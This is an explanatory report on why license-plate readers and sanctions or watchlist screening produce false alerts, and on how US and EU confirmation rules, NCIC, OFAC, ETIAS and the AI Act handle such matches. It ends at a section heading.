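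404 Media also reported that LAPD had pulled over 161 innocent people, which the inspector general did not say. Department policy requires officers to try to verify an alert before a stop, so in some of these cases an officer may have looked up the plate, seen that the car was no longer listed as stolen and driven on. In others, officers may have ordered an innocent driver out at gunpoint. Officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests, but the review has no comparable figure for the 161 cases.

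According to 404 Media, LAPD let its contract with Flock expire after the review, but the 161 alerts came from Axon's cameras. Another supplier's cameras would have produced the same false alerts from the same out-of-date lists.

The police established whether the car was stolen in 498 cases: 161 false alerts and 337 recoveries. False alerts therefore made up about 32 percent of these cases. That is a high proportion for an alert that can lead to a stop at gunpoint, but the figure is only indicative, and the true one could be higher or lower.

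The main difficulty is that the system records "no action taken" when an officer picks nothing from the menu, so the 4,575 include an unknown number of recoveries and false alarms. False alarms may be more likely to go unrecorded, because a recovered car needs a report and often a tow truck, while an officer who finds that a car is not stolen can leave. If so, the true share of false alarms is above 32 percent. But the menu allows only one outcome, so an officer who recovers a car and arrests the driver may record only the arrest, and the 337 may leave out some recoveries. If all 68 arrests were additional genuine hits, the share would fall to about 28 percent.

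The 32 percent figure also doesn't show what share of the hot list is out of date, because officers decide which alerts to follow up and may pass over those that look doubtful. The 161 alerts amount to about 2.7 percent of the 5,911 flagged plates, but that is no better an estimate, because for most of the other plates nobody recorded whether the car was stolen. The inspector general recommended a standard way of documenting stops that begin with an alert, which would let a future review replace the 32 percent with a proper measurement.

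### What expiry dates buy

The Los Angeles cameras compare plates with three hot lists, which have different rules for removing entries. California's Department of Justice keeps one, which includes plates from police across the state. A plate stays on it until someone locates the car and the force that entered the plate removes it. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department adds and removes the plates on its own list, where entries do not expire automatically. On LAPD's list, entries that staff make by hand expire after three days.

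An expiry date limits how long a forgotten entry can cause harm. A forgotten manual entry on LAPD's list can produce false alerts for three days at most, even if nobody notices it, whereas a plate on a list without expiry dates can produce them for years. Expiry also limits the harm from entries that were wrong from the start. The three Colorado drivers whose plates officers had listed by mistake would have been exposed to false alerts for only a few days if those entries had expired as quickly.

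Expiry dates matter most for the lists that officers compile themselves. The dispatch manual describes a Flock feature that lets officers and detectives put a car of interest on a personal hot list. NCIC's validation cycle covers only NCIC's own records, so if the officer forgets about the car or changes jobs, an expiry date may be the only thing that removes the plate.

Time limits on entries can cause missed alerts. With a three-day limit, a car thief who keeps out of sight for four days will not trigger an alert unless someone renews the entry. Three days may be long enough for a car that witnesses saw leaving a robbery, since the robbers will probably abandon it soon, but it is far too short for an ordinary theft, because the car may be missing for months. Even for one case, there is no single right limit. Hofer was driving the car within two months of the theft, so a 90-day limit would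 not have helped him. A three-day limit would have, but it might also have taken the plate off the list while the thief still had the car.

NCIC keeps a stolen-car entry for the rest of the year of entry plus four years, and police chiefs have objected even to that limit. The International Association of Chiefs of Police argued in *To Enhance the FBI NCIC's Ability to Assist Law Enforcement* that an entry should stay "historically active" unless police recover the car or the force that entered the record deletes it. Forces do run into the limit. UCJIS's training slides, *NCIC Offline Searches and Dissemination Log Requests* (2024), include a question from someone who has just validated a car and found that it is no longer in NCIC. The answer given is that if nobody cleared the record, its retention period may have ended.

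A force can enter a stolen car again after its record expires. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *2026 Inservice Training* (2026) allows this if the car is still missing, and the state's validation handout requires the force to contact the person who reported the theft first. An expiry date with a right of renewal is therefore a validation that nobody can skip, because the record disappears unless someone checks whether it is still true. Renewals take staff time, and the amount rises steeply as the limit gets shorter. A car missing for a year would need one renewal under a six-month limit and more than a hundred under a three-day one, and officers who have to renew entries that often may stop checking whether they are still true.

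Alerts and records can have different time limits. A force could take a plate off the hot list after a few months but keep the theft record in NCIC, where an officer who ran the plate for another reason would still find it. This would meet part of the chiefs' objection, though a stolen car could then drive past a camera without setting off an alert. A milder option is to keep the alert and show the officer how old its information is. In Los Angeles, an alert does not immediately show even why the plate is on the list, so the officer has to look that up. Yet the Minnesota file of 2009 already included a date for each entry and a time for the whole file, so a plate reader using it had the data to show that a theft was three years old or that the list was eleven hours out of date.

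## How matching produces false alerts, and what an alert is worth

A match error can send police after the wrong car even if the hot list is up to date. Wanted cars and people are so rare that even a very small error rate can make most alerts false.

### How a camera turns a plate into an alert

The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) describes how the matching works. A camera on a pole or a patrol car takes a colour image. Software uses optical character recognition to extract the plate number from the image, stores it with the date, time and place, and compares it with the hot lists.

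CBS News cites glare and misaligned cameras as common causes of license plate misreads, and the Institute for Justice adds dirt and plate holders. Even in a clear image, a camera can confuse characters that look alike, such as 0 and O, 8 and B, or 2 and 7. In Española, New Mexico, a camera read a final 2 as a 7, and police handcuffed a 12-year-old girl whose older sister was driving. In Toledo, Ohio, a camera read a 7 as a 2, and officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours.

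Most misreads do no harm, because the wrong number is not on any hot list. The Institute for Justice calculates that Flock's cameras make well over a billion inaccurate readings a month, based on the company's claim that they accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates. Some of the other seven may be plates that the cameras failed to read at all. The tiny fraction of errors that can set off an alert tend to affect the same people repeatedly. If a driver's plate matches a stolen car's except for a 9 in place of an 8, the driver may trigger an alert at camera after camera.

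A correctly read number can also match the wrong car. Different states can issue the same number, and Seattle's plate readers do not identify the issuing state, according to the Seattle Office of Inspector General's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (2023). A Washington car can therefore set off an alert for a stolen Oregon car, much as Brittney Gilliam's SUV in Colorado matched a motorcycle from Montana. Plate type can cause the same problem. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an article by the public relations firm Red Banyan, cites an Illinois State Police manual according to which NCIC searches ignore plate type, so a trailer's plate can match an entry for a passenger car.

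Some systems match parts of plates on purpose. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes a Flock representative about a case in which police were looking for 34 DTM and the car's plate was 34 10 DTM. The software checked only whether the plate contained the listed characters. The representative said that police want such alerts because they sometimes have only part of a plate, and that Flock tries to train officers to spot the difference. The number of possible matches grows quickly with each missing character. If police know five characters of a seven-character plate, letters and digits can fill the two gaps in up to 36 × 36, or 1,296, ways, although states' plate formats rule out many of them.

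People can also move plates from one car to another. Seattle officers once checked with dispatch that both the plate and the vehicle matched a stolen car, then stopped the driver with guns drawn. They found only after comparing vehicle identification numbers that somebody had put the stolen plate on another car of the same make, model and colour.

### Misreads in Roseville and Seattle

The most widely quoted misread figure comes from an analysis by police in Roseville, California, whose records Business Insider obtained. According to the department's website, 1,011 of 1,427 license plate camera alerts for stolen or felony vehicles (71 percent) were misreads, and 416 were correct matches. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024, or about two a day. The department says that none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest,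 because its staff check alerts before acting.

The headline is misleading because the 71 percent covers only plates that set off an alert, and the department does not say how many others its cameras read. The figure also counts alerts, so the same car can be counted more than once. Red Banyan, drawing on the Business Insider report, describes one resident whose plate the software misread at least six times, until dispatchers had memorized it. The 416 correct matches were not necessarily all stolen cars, because a correct match means only that the camera correctly read a listed number, and the owner may already have had the car back.

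According to Carscoops, Flock blames the unusual installation, saying that Roseville wanted rear-facing cameras, mounted them higher and farther from traffic than Flock normally recommends, and used older hardware. This may well explain much of the problem, but the false alerts continued after the two years in the analysis. Red Banyan reports that in April 2025 a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* adds that the cameras also failed to flag some wanted vehicles, so Roseville was not simply accepting more false alerts in exchange for missing fewer wanted vehicles.

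High rates of false alerts also predate Flock's dominance of the market. TheBlaze's *License plate readers in this city track 263,430 cars* (2014) cites a police staff report from Menlo Park, California, which found that the "vast majority" of 141 hits were false reads.

Seattle's figures are more useful in one respect, because they include the number of plates read. They come from eleven police cars, each with three cameras.

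| Seattle patrol cars | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Plates read | 5,888,081 | 4,589,514 |
| Hits | 5,691 | 4,683 |
| Hits that were misreads | 976 | 948 |

Over the two years, about 19 percent of hits were misreads, or one misread for every 5,400 plates read. The Seattle Office of Inspector General says this is probably an undercount, because officers do not always log misreads properly.

The ratio of misreads to correct matches was about ten times as high in Roseville as in Seattle. Worse cameras in Roseville and incomplete logging in Seattle could each explain some of the gap. The hot lists may also differ. Roseville's analysis covered only stolen and felony vehicles, while Seattle's list also draws on state licensing data and the department's own investigations, so it may produce more correct matches. Nobody can tell how much each factor matters without knowing how many plates Roseville's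 cameras read.

### Exact and fuzzy name matching

Banks have a similar problem when they check customers' names against sanctions lists, which name people and organisations that banks and other businesses may not deal with. The main US lists come from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The simplest way to screen a customer is exact matching, which produces an alert only if the customer's name is identical to a listed one. It misses anyone whose name the bank has spelled differently. AML Analytics' *Fuzzy Matching in AML Screening* (2026), a guide from a compliance company, describes a £160,000 fine that the UK sanctions office imposed on the Bank of Scotland in November 2025. The bank's system produced no alert for a sanctioned customer because it could not match two Latin-alphabet spellings of a Russian name.

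Most banks therefore use fuzzy matching, which gives each pair of names a similarity score, often from 0 to 100, and produces an alert if the score reaches a threshold. One common method, Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other.

Two pairs of names from a Federal Reserve study show the weakness of this method. "NPC International" and "N.P.C. Int'l" are the same company, but it takes 12 edits to turn one into the other. "NVC International" is a different company but is one edit away from "NPC International", which gives it a score of about 94. A bank with a threshold of 90 would get an alert for the wrong company and miss the right one. Removing punctuation and spelling out abbreviations before the comparison would make the first pair identical. The wrong company would still score 94, and raising the threshold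 to 95 to remove that false alert would also lose genuine matches with a small spelling difference.

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do better. The study paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a plausible variant, and a similar-looking but different entry, making 2,756 pairs. One model, GPT-4o, helped write the variants and lookalikes. Eight other models then scored every pair from 0 to 100.

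Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11 percent more of the true matches. The four smaller models produced 80 percent fewer, with the same gain in detection. The language models mostly gave scores near 0 or near 100, so changing the threshold had little effect on their results. An edit count treats every character alike, whereas a language model can treat "Int'l" as an abbreviation and the change from P to V as a different name.

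These are relative improvements, and the paper does not give the absolute false-positive rate that a bank would need to predict how many alerts it would get. The test was also easier than real screening in some ways. All the entries came from ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet, and the researchers left out people's names because OFAC's lists contain so many phonetic spellings of them. The study therefore did not test the kind of error that the Bank of Scotland made.

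The larger models were also slow, taking almost half a second per comparison, while the fuzzy methods made 400 comparisons in about seven thousandths of a second. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a combined system. It first accepted identical names, then used a fuzzy score to reject pairs below 45 and accept those above 98, and sent only the rest to a language model. This cut the larger models' running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy.

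Some companies have begun to use language models for similar work. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a trial in which two models judge whether entries on different watchlists are about the same person or organisation. One acts as an analyst, the other looks for reasons to doubt its decision, and a person decides if they disagree.

### Two people with the same name

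Better text comparison cannot distinguish between two people with identical names. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California, but the salesman refused to sell him one, saying he was on "a terrorist list". Ramirez was not on one, but the dealer had bought a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit agencies, and its first page carried an alert that his name matched one in OFAC's database.

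The papers that TransUnion (2020) filed with the Supreme Court include the details in that report. The report named two people on the list, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, with a birth date in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, with one in the 1960s. The same report showed that the customer's middle initial was L and his birth year was 1976, which ruled out both matches.

TransUnion's software compared only first and last names. The Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020) found that the company could have run more accurate searches, and that another appeals court had warned it about the practice in 2010. In that earlier case, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook (2010), a bank-compliance newsletter, TransUnion had linked Sandra Jean Cortez to Sandra Cortez Quintero, who had a different birth date. A car dealer worked out the mistake and approved Cortez's loan.

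Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. According to Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021), the evidence showed that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to third parties. So many alerts are unsurprising, since the system ignored birth dates. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021) quotes Justice Brett Kavanaugh as saying that "thousands of law-abiding Americans" happen to share a first and last name with someone on the list.

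Comparing birth dates can remove most false matches. For a rough estimate, suppose the people who share a listed person's name have birth dates spread evenly over 50 years. Requiring the same birth year would remove 98 percent of the false matches, and requiring the same full date would leave only about one in 18,000. If a record gives only the decade, as the second one in Ramirez's report does, the check would still remove 80 percent.

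A rule that requires birth dates to match exactly would miss some people who belong on the list, because lists contain wrong and missing birth dates, as the audits of the terrorist watchlist found. Software can instead ask for another identifier when the dates differ by a few days or have the day and month swapped, and treat a difference of 25 years as strong evidence of a mistaken match. If the record has no birth date, the alert needs to be checked against another identifier, such as nationality or a passport number.

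### Why most alerts can be false

What an alert is worth depends on the base rate, the share of all passing cars or customers that really are on the list. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, combines the base rate with the accuracy of the match. In words, the share of alerts that are true matches equals the number of true matches divided by the number of true and false matches together. In symbols, with L for "this car is on the list" and A for "there is an alert":

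P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) / [P(A | L) × P(L) + P(A | not L) × P(not L)]

P(L | A) is the probability that a car is on the list, given an alert. P(A | L) is the probability of an alert, given that the car is on the list. People often confuse the two, but they can be very different.

Suppose a million cars pass a camera and 100 of them are on the hot list. The camera reads 93 of those 100 plates correctly, giving 93 true matches. It also misreads one in 10,000 of the other 999,900 plates as a listed one, giving about 100 false matches. The police get about 193 alerts, and about 48 percent of them are for a car on the list.

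Some of those 93 cars will no longer be wanted. If 70 percent of the listed records are current, about 65 of the 193 alerts (34 percent) are correct. The 70 percent is an assumption, but it is close to the share of checked cars that were in fact stolen in the Los Angeles review.

In this example the camera does very well by the usual measure, giving the right result for 99.99 percent of the cars that pass. It misses seven listed cars and wrongly flags 100 others. Yet most of its alerts are false, because almost 10,000 unlisted cars pass for every listed one.

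A camera that misreads seven plates in 100 can still produce only one false match in 10,000, because a misread causes an alert only if the wrong number happens to be on the hot list. The two figures are consistent if one wrong number in 700 is on the list. Doubling the length of the list roughly doubles that chance, so a longer list produces more false matches even if the cameras stay the same.

Seattle officers logged one false match per 5,400 plates, almost twice the rate in the example, yet a much smaller share of their alerts were false. This is probably because about one plate in 1,240 was a correct match, compared with roughly one in 10,000 in the example.

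Red Banyan uses the same reasoning to explain Roseville's false alerts. It assumes that one car in 1,000 is wanted and that one in 400 of the others triggers a false match, so 71 percent of alerts are false. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumed false-match rate is about 14 times the rate Seattle logged. The rarity of wanted cars explains Roseville's false alerts only if they were much rarer there than in Seattle. Otherwise, the cameras must have misread plates unusually often.

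Suppliers' accuracy figures do not show what share of alerts are right, partly because they measure different things. Jalopnik notes that Flock has claimed accuracy of 93 to 99 percent. One of its published figures, according to Red Banyan, is more than 96 percent for individual characters. At 96 percent, if errors in each character were independent, a seven-character plate would be read entirely correctly only 75 percent of the time (0.96^7). The real share is probably higher, because a blurred image tends to cause several errors on the same plate, which leaves more plates with none. But even the share of plates read correctly is not the share of alerts that are right, so police have to count their alerts and check them, as Roseville did.

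### Which improvement helps most

In the example, 34 percent of alerts are right. The table shows how that share changes if one fault is halved or removed while the others stay the same.

| Fault | Alerts right if halved | Alerts right if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera misses 7 in 100 listed plates | 34% | 35% |
| Camera misreads 1 in 10,000 other plates as listed | 46% | 70% |
| 30 in 100 listed records are out of date | 41% | 48% |

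Catching the seven missed cars hardly changes the share of alerts that are correct, although it matters to the cars' owners. Removing false matches raises that share most, but not above 70 percent, because the outdated records remain. In practice, a sharper camera would probably reduce both kinds of reading error.

Which error to fix first depends on the share of cars that are on the list. Suppose 1,000 of the million cars are listed instead of 100. There are then 930 true matches and still about 100 false ones, so 90 percent of alerts match a listed car and 63 percent are right. Removing the false matches would raise that 63 percent to 70, while removing the outdated records would raise it to 90. A police force can decide where to start by comparing the share of alerts that match a listed car with the share of those matches whose records are current. The lower share has more room for improvement.

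The same arithmetic applies to banks. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 sanctions alerts, of which 50 are genuine, and a language model improves its screening by as much as in Allen and Hatfield's test. False alerts would fall from 950 to 76, and genuine ones would rise to about 55. Staff would have far fewer alerts to read, but more than half would still be about the wrong customer. Half the pairs in the test were true matches, a far higher proportion than any bank would find among its customers.

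Checking another piece of information can improve the accuracy of alerts more than reading the plate better. Suppose software also compares the car's make and colour with the record, and that these agree for 95 percent of the true matches but only 5 percent of the false ones. Of the original 193 alerts, about 88 true and five false matches would remain, so 95 percent of the remaining alerts would match a listed car. About 66 percent would be right after allowing for outdated records. Comparing make and colour would have exposed the mistake in Denise Green's case.

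The extra check must not be prone to the same errors as the first. Reading a plate again with the same software adds little if the software confuses the same two characters each time. Carscoops reports that Roseville's cameras kept reading the 9 on one driver's plate as an 8. Each new alert looked like further evidence that a stolen car was in town.

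## What confirmation rules require

Even very good matching will produce some false alerts, and someone has to identify them before acting. US police forces do this through hit confirmation. The agency that receives the alert asks the agency that entered the record whether the record is still valid and whether it describes the person or thing that was found.

### The hit and the comparison

The vehicle chapter posted by UCJIS includes a sample exchange. A police agency in Washington state sends NCIC a query about a Maryland licence plate. NCIC replies that the plate belongs to a stolen vehicle, a brown 1995 Pontiac with a dent in the rear left fender. The reply also gives the VIN, the date of the theft, and the name and telephone number of the Maryland police department that entered the record. It ends with an instruction to confirm the record with that department immediately.

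Before sending any request, the police have to compare the car in front of them with the reply. The chapter calls it "essential" to compare all the identifying data, which here means the make, colour, VIN and dent as well as the plate. Some NCIC replies carry a warning to verify everything before going further, because the search was loose. For example, when police query a plate, NCIC also checks the number against cars connected with felonies but ignores the state, so a car from Washington can produce a hit on one from Maryland.

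Searches for people are looser still. NCIC turns the surname into a code for how it sounds, then searches for records with the same code and date of birth. The Illinois State Police's *LEADS Operating Manual Hit Procedure Chapter* (2021), a guide to the state's police computer network, shows that a query about Curt Burke can return a record for a John Burke with the same date of birth.

In Illinois, the dispatcher first compares the text of the query with the text of the reply, using set rules. If the surnames neither match nor sound alike, the dispatcher treats the hit as invalid and does not pass it on. A VIN that differs in one character still counts as a possible match if both vehicles are of the same type, but one that differs in three does not. When a hit is close but inexact, the dispatcher says "no exact match" over the radio and reads out the difference. The officer then compares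 the description with the actual person or car.

The Illinois chapter is partly a model that forces can adapt, so it doesn't show what every officer in the state must do.

### The request and the answer

If the car or person appears to match, the agency sends a confirmation request, normally over Nlets, a network that connects police agencies across the country. According to Nlets' *Hit Confirmation Transactions (YQ/YR)*, a request about a stolen car includes the priority, a case number, the record's NCIC number, the name of the person asking, and either the plate or the VIN. The year and make are optional. The request has no separate field for the colour, though the sender can add up to 500 characters of remarks.

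A confirmation request is either urgent or routine. An urgent request needs an answer within ten minutes and is for cases such as a suspect whom police are holding only because of the hit. A routine request needs an answer within an hour. Examples of routine cases in the U.S. Department of Justice's *24x7 Hit Confirmation Requirements* (2020) are a person already in custody on local charges and stolen property that police have found without a suspect.

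The entering agency then does its own check. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Hit Confirmation Policy*, a template for tribal agencies, lists the steps:

1. Make sure that the person or property is the one in the record.
2. Check the agency's own files to see whether the warrant, theft report or other basis for the record is still valid and outstanding.
3. Tell the other agency what should happen next, such as whether the entering agency will have a suspect brought back from another state, or how to return a car to its owner.
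4. Send the answer over Nlets, even if somebody has already given it by telephone.

The agency can answer yes, no, "in process", or valid but awaiting a decision on extradition. For either of the last two, it must state how many hours it needs.

The ten minutes are therefore a deadline for answering the request, not for confirming the record. NCIC accepts a confirmation, a rejection or a notice of the specific time needed to confirm or reject. Under the template for tribal agencies, an agency can answer a routine request by putting off confirmation until nine o'clock on the next normal working day. If a request arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the agency could promise to confirm or reject the record on Monday morning, 63 hours later, and still meet the one-hour deadline. Illinois describes its ten-minute rule even more loosely, as a duty to confirm or acknowledge the request. An acknowledgement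 that doesn't give a specific time would not satisfy the NCIC rule.

A delay like this does little harm if the car is in a police garage, but much more if its driver is in handcuffs.

Somebody has to be available to answer at any hour, which is hard for a small agency, so it can arrange for another agency, such as the county's dispatch centre, to confirm its records. Under the template, the agency that entered the records is to send its partner updates "daily or immediately" when it clears or cancels one. With daily updates, the person answering at night may be looking at that morning's list. The confirmation would then rely on a copy, which is also the weakness of a hot list.

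A truthful confirmation can also be about the wrong car. Suppose a camera misreads a plate and the officer puts the misread number in the request without looking at the car. The entering agency checks its file, finds that the car with that number is still missing, and confirms the record. It has never seen the car the officer is following, and the request may contain nothing that would reveal the error. The roadside comparison and the request to the record owner therefore cannot replace each other.

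### What police must not do before confirmation

NCIC lists six actions that an agency must not take on a hit until it has confirmed it:

- arresting a wanted person
- detaining a missing person
- seizing stolen property
- charging someone with violating a protection order
- refusing someone a gun purchase
- refusing someone access to explosives

The list is not exhaustive. Police must also confirm a hit when they are already holding someone on local charges who appears to be wanted elsewhere, if the other agency would have the person brought back.

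The list does not include stopping a car or pointing a gun at the driver. The urgent priority exists partly for cases in which a hit is the only basis for detaining a suspect, which means police may be holding someone while they wait for confirmation. The Illinois State Police chapter explicitly states that an unconfirmed hit can be reasonable grounds for detaining people and property at the scene, but police must wait for documented confirmation before making an arrest or recovering property.

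Under this wording, the deputies who stopped Brian Hofer could have drawn their guns and then sent an urgent request without breaking the confirmation rule. Courts decide separately, on the facts, whether such a stop is lawful, as the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Chinaryan* shows.

It is reasonable not to require confirmation before an ordinary stop, because an officer often cannot read the VIN or identify the driver until the car has stopped, and a thief may get away during a ten-minute wait. These reasons are weaker for a stop at gunpoint. An officer who follows a car for several minutes while waiting for backup could have a dispatcher send the confirmation request during that time. The NCIC rule does not require this before a high-risk stop, but a rule could, with an exception for immediate danger.

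The manual's statement refers to arrest, but the FBI has also used broader wording that could easily make the rule seem stricter to the public than it is. The FBI's *National Crime Information Center (NCIC)*, a web page from about 2017, described a hit as "not probable cause for an officer to take action" until the agency that received the hit had contacted the agency that entered the record.

### What a confirmed hit proves

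US police need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning enough facts to reasonably believe that the person has committed a crime. Under the NCIC rules, a hit alone is not probable cause, because it indicates only that someone may have filed a theft report or that a court may have issued a warrant. A confirmed hit is sometimes enough, depending on the kind of record and, for stolen property, on its age.

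Under NCIC rules, a confirmed warrant is sufficient for an arrest however long it has been in the system. A confirmed vehicle theft record would probably support arresting the driver if the theft had just happened, but after a year or two, officers need other evidence against the driver.

The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Sample TIME System Policy* (2026), a model policy for police forces that use the state's network, gives this general rule: "As the time increases, the significance of the hit decreases." It tells officers to consider the date of the theft when deciding whether to make an arrest. A hit alone might be enough if the theft was very recent, or if the record shows that the car was recently used in a bank robbery or is in the hands of fugitives.

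As time passes after a theft, it becomes less safe to infer that the person driving the stolen car stole it, since the driver may be an innocent buyer. The entering agency can therefore correctly answer "yes" when asked to confirm that the car is stolen, yet tell the officer very little about the driver. A warrant does not have this problem because it names the person police want.

Under NCIC guidance, police should not treat the absence of a record as proof that a person is not wanted or that a car is not stolen.

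### When nobody answers

If the agency gets no proper answer by the deadline, it sends a second request. Nlets automatically copies this request to the office that runs the police network in the entering agency's state. A third request also goes to the FBI. The state official responsible for the entering agency must cancel the record.

An agency that fails to answer a confirmation request loses its record. This gives agencies a reason to staff the telephone, but it does not help a detained driver quickly. Under the Illinois procedure, a dispatcher waits ten minutes after the first request and another ten after the second before contacting the entering agency by telephone or radio, so a driver could spend 20 minutes at the roadside before that contact. The confirmation rules forbid an arrest on the hit during this time, but they do not limit how long officers can hold the driver or provide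 for the driver's release if the agency does not answer.

Police should keep the confirmation messages and note who received the information and when. According to NCIC, this evidence may be useful if someone later sues over a false arrest.

### The call to the Threat Screening Center

Some NCIC files do not need confirmation, including those on gang members, people on supervised release, people with a history of violence, and suspected terrorists. These files are meant to warn officers or help an investigation, and the reply includes an instruction to police not to arrest or detain someone because of the record alone.

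A terrorist watchlist alert includes instructions for the officer to telephone the Threat Screening Center and not to reveal to the person that he or she may be on the list. According to a GAO report published in January 2026, an analyst at the centre asks about the person, may request more details, such as a description of the vehicle, and may search other databases. The analyst then tries to decide whether the person matches the watchlist record.

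Unlike hit confirmation, the call is optional. Centre officials told GAO that the alert advises officers to call but leaves the decision to them. The officials said that reports of every potential match, including those that officers had already ruled out, would overload the call centre.

The check also must not make the stop longer. For most kinds of watchlist alert, the instructions are to call during the encounter or, if that would prolong it, immediately afterwards. If the alert shows that there is a warrant but the search has not produced it, the officer should call at once but still must not extend the encounter. The FBI's *National Crime Information Center (NCIC) Technical and Operational Update (TOU) 21-3* (2021) contains nearly the same instructions, so they are not new. (It also dates the centre's present name to January 2021, so police systems were using that name well before March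 2025.)

A confirmed watchlist match does not allow the officer to arrest anyone without other grounds, such as a separate warrant in NCIC. A mistaken identification by telephone should therefore do less immediate harm than a mistaken confirmation of a warrant, though it can still add a false encounter to somebody's record.

### Weaker and more selective duties

The Los Angeles Police Department requires less of its officers when the alert comes from a plate reader: they should "attempt to verify" it before they stop the car. Normally the obvious way to do this is to look up the plate again, which would show whether another force had cleared the record since the hot list was last updated. But an officer who tries and fails to verify the alert has still made an attempt and can go ahead with the stop. Even a successful look-up won't show that a stolen car has been recovered if nobody has entered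 the recovery.

Los Angeles requires a weak check before a stop, while NCIC requires a stronger one before an arrest or seizure. Los Angeles officers must still follow the NCIC rule before seizing a car because of an NCIC record.

Banks can resolve most possible sanctions matches themselves, following steps on the website of OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. They first check that the alert concerns a sanctions list and that it has not matched, say, a person with a ship. They can dismiss the alert if the listed person has two or more names and only one matches. Otherwise, they compare the full entry with everything they know about the customer, including the address, nationality, and date and place of birth. If they lack these details, they should get them. They should call OFAC only if there are several similarities or exact matches.

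This puts the easy checks first and involves the record owner only in difficult cases. It would have cleared Sergio Ramirez at the car dealership. The guidance sets no deadline for OFAC to answer. If the match is genuine and the sanctions require the bank to block the customer's property, the bank must block it and then report the block within ten business days. The bank reports after it has acted, so the report is not a confirmation step.

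### European rules on human review

Several EU laws require a person to check an automated match, but they differ in whether that person must consult the record owner.

Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, which compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out suspicious travellers. Article 6(5) requires the unit to review every positive match individually "by non-automated means" to see whether the authorities need to act. Article 7(6) forbids those authorities to rely only on the automated processing when they take a decision that seriously affects someone. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments must give the reviewers clear and precise rules for their analysis.

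The directive sets no time limit for the review and contains no instruction to contact whoever entered the record. A reviewer who compares a booking with a database entry can notice that two people share a name, but may have no way to tell that the entry is out of date. If the review shows that a match was false, the unit can keep that result for a time to avoid flagging the same passenger again. NCIC's confirmation procedure has no equivalent step for keeping a record of false matches.

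The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) also involves the record owner. It is for visitors who do not need a visa, and the EU planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026. Software compares each application with several databases. If it finds a match, a central unit at the EU border agency Frontex has up to 12 hours to check whether the applicant is the person in the record. The unit removes false matches, and if no matches remain, the system grants the authorisation automatically.

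If the match is confirmed or doubts remain, the application goes to a national unit, normally in a country that supplied the data behind the match. The unit generally has to decide within 96 hours of a valid application, or later if it needs more information. It may have to consult other countries whose data also matched, and they have 60 hours to reply. If a country does not reply, the regulation treats its silence as approval of the application. ETIAS can take days because the applicant is usually still at home, rather than waiting at a roadside police stop.

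Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. The organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a check for match errors, and neither person has to check whether the watchlist entry is still valid. Two careful reviewers could therefore correctly identify someone whose warrant a court withdrew the day before. They may also make the same mistake if they both look at the same blurred image.

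The article does not require two people for police, migration, border or asylum uses where that requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because these are some of the most likely uses of such systems.

Article 14(5) does not apply yet either. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. A narrower rule, Article 5(3), has applied since February 2025. When police use live biometric identification in public places, it prohibits any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person if the decision is based solely on the system's output. The decision therefore needs some basis beyond the match, but the rule does not require two reviewers.

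### The rules compared

| Rule | Who confirms | Against which source | Before which action | Within what time | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCIC hit confirmation | The officer's agency and the entering agency | The person or property; the entering agency's file | Arrest, seizure and other listed actions, but not a stop | Ten minutes or one hour to confirm, reject or give a time | Second and third requests; the state official must cancel the record |
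| Threat Screening Center call | An analyst at the centre | The watchlist record and other databases | None; the alert does not justify arrest or detention | During the encounter without prolonging it, or for most alerts afterwards | Still no arrest or detention on the alert alone |
| Los Angeles plate-reader policy | The officer | Normally a new look-up of the plate | A stop, but the duty is only to attempt the check | Before the stop | The officer can still stop the car |
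| OFAC guidance on possible matches | The bank, then OFAC if the match looks strong | The full sanctions entry and the customer's details | Treating the customer as the sanctioned person | No set time for OFAC's answer | No set outcome |
| EU Passenger Name Record Directive | A person at the passenger information unit | The match and the data behind it | Decisions that seriously affect the passenger | No set time | No set outcome |
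| ETIAS | The central unit, then a national unit | The application and the record; other countries that supplied matching data | Refusing authorisation because of a match | 12 hours for the central check; generally 96 hours for a decision | Silence from a consulted country counts as approval |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5), from 2 December 2027 | At least two competent people, separately | No particular source specified | Any action or decision based on the identification | No set time | No action without both confirmations, unless an exception applies |

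## How well confirmation works in practice

In the few places that have counted the results, confirmation stops a large share of the alerts that reach it. Most of these counts are old, and they cover only alerts that somebody checked. Many of the known mistakes happened because nobody checked, or because officers acted before the answer arrived.

### Calls about the terrorist watchlist

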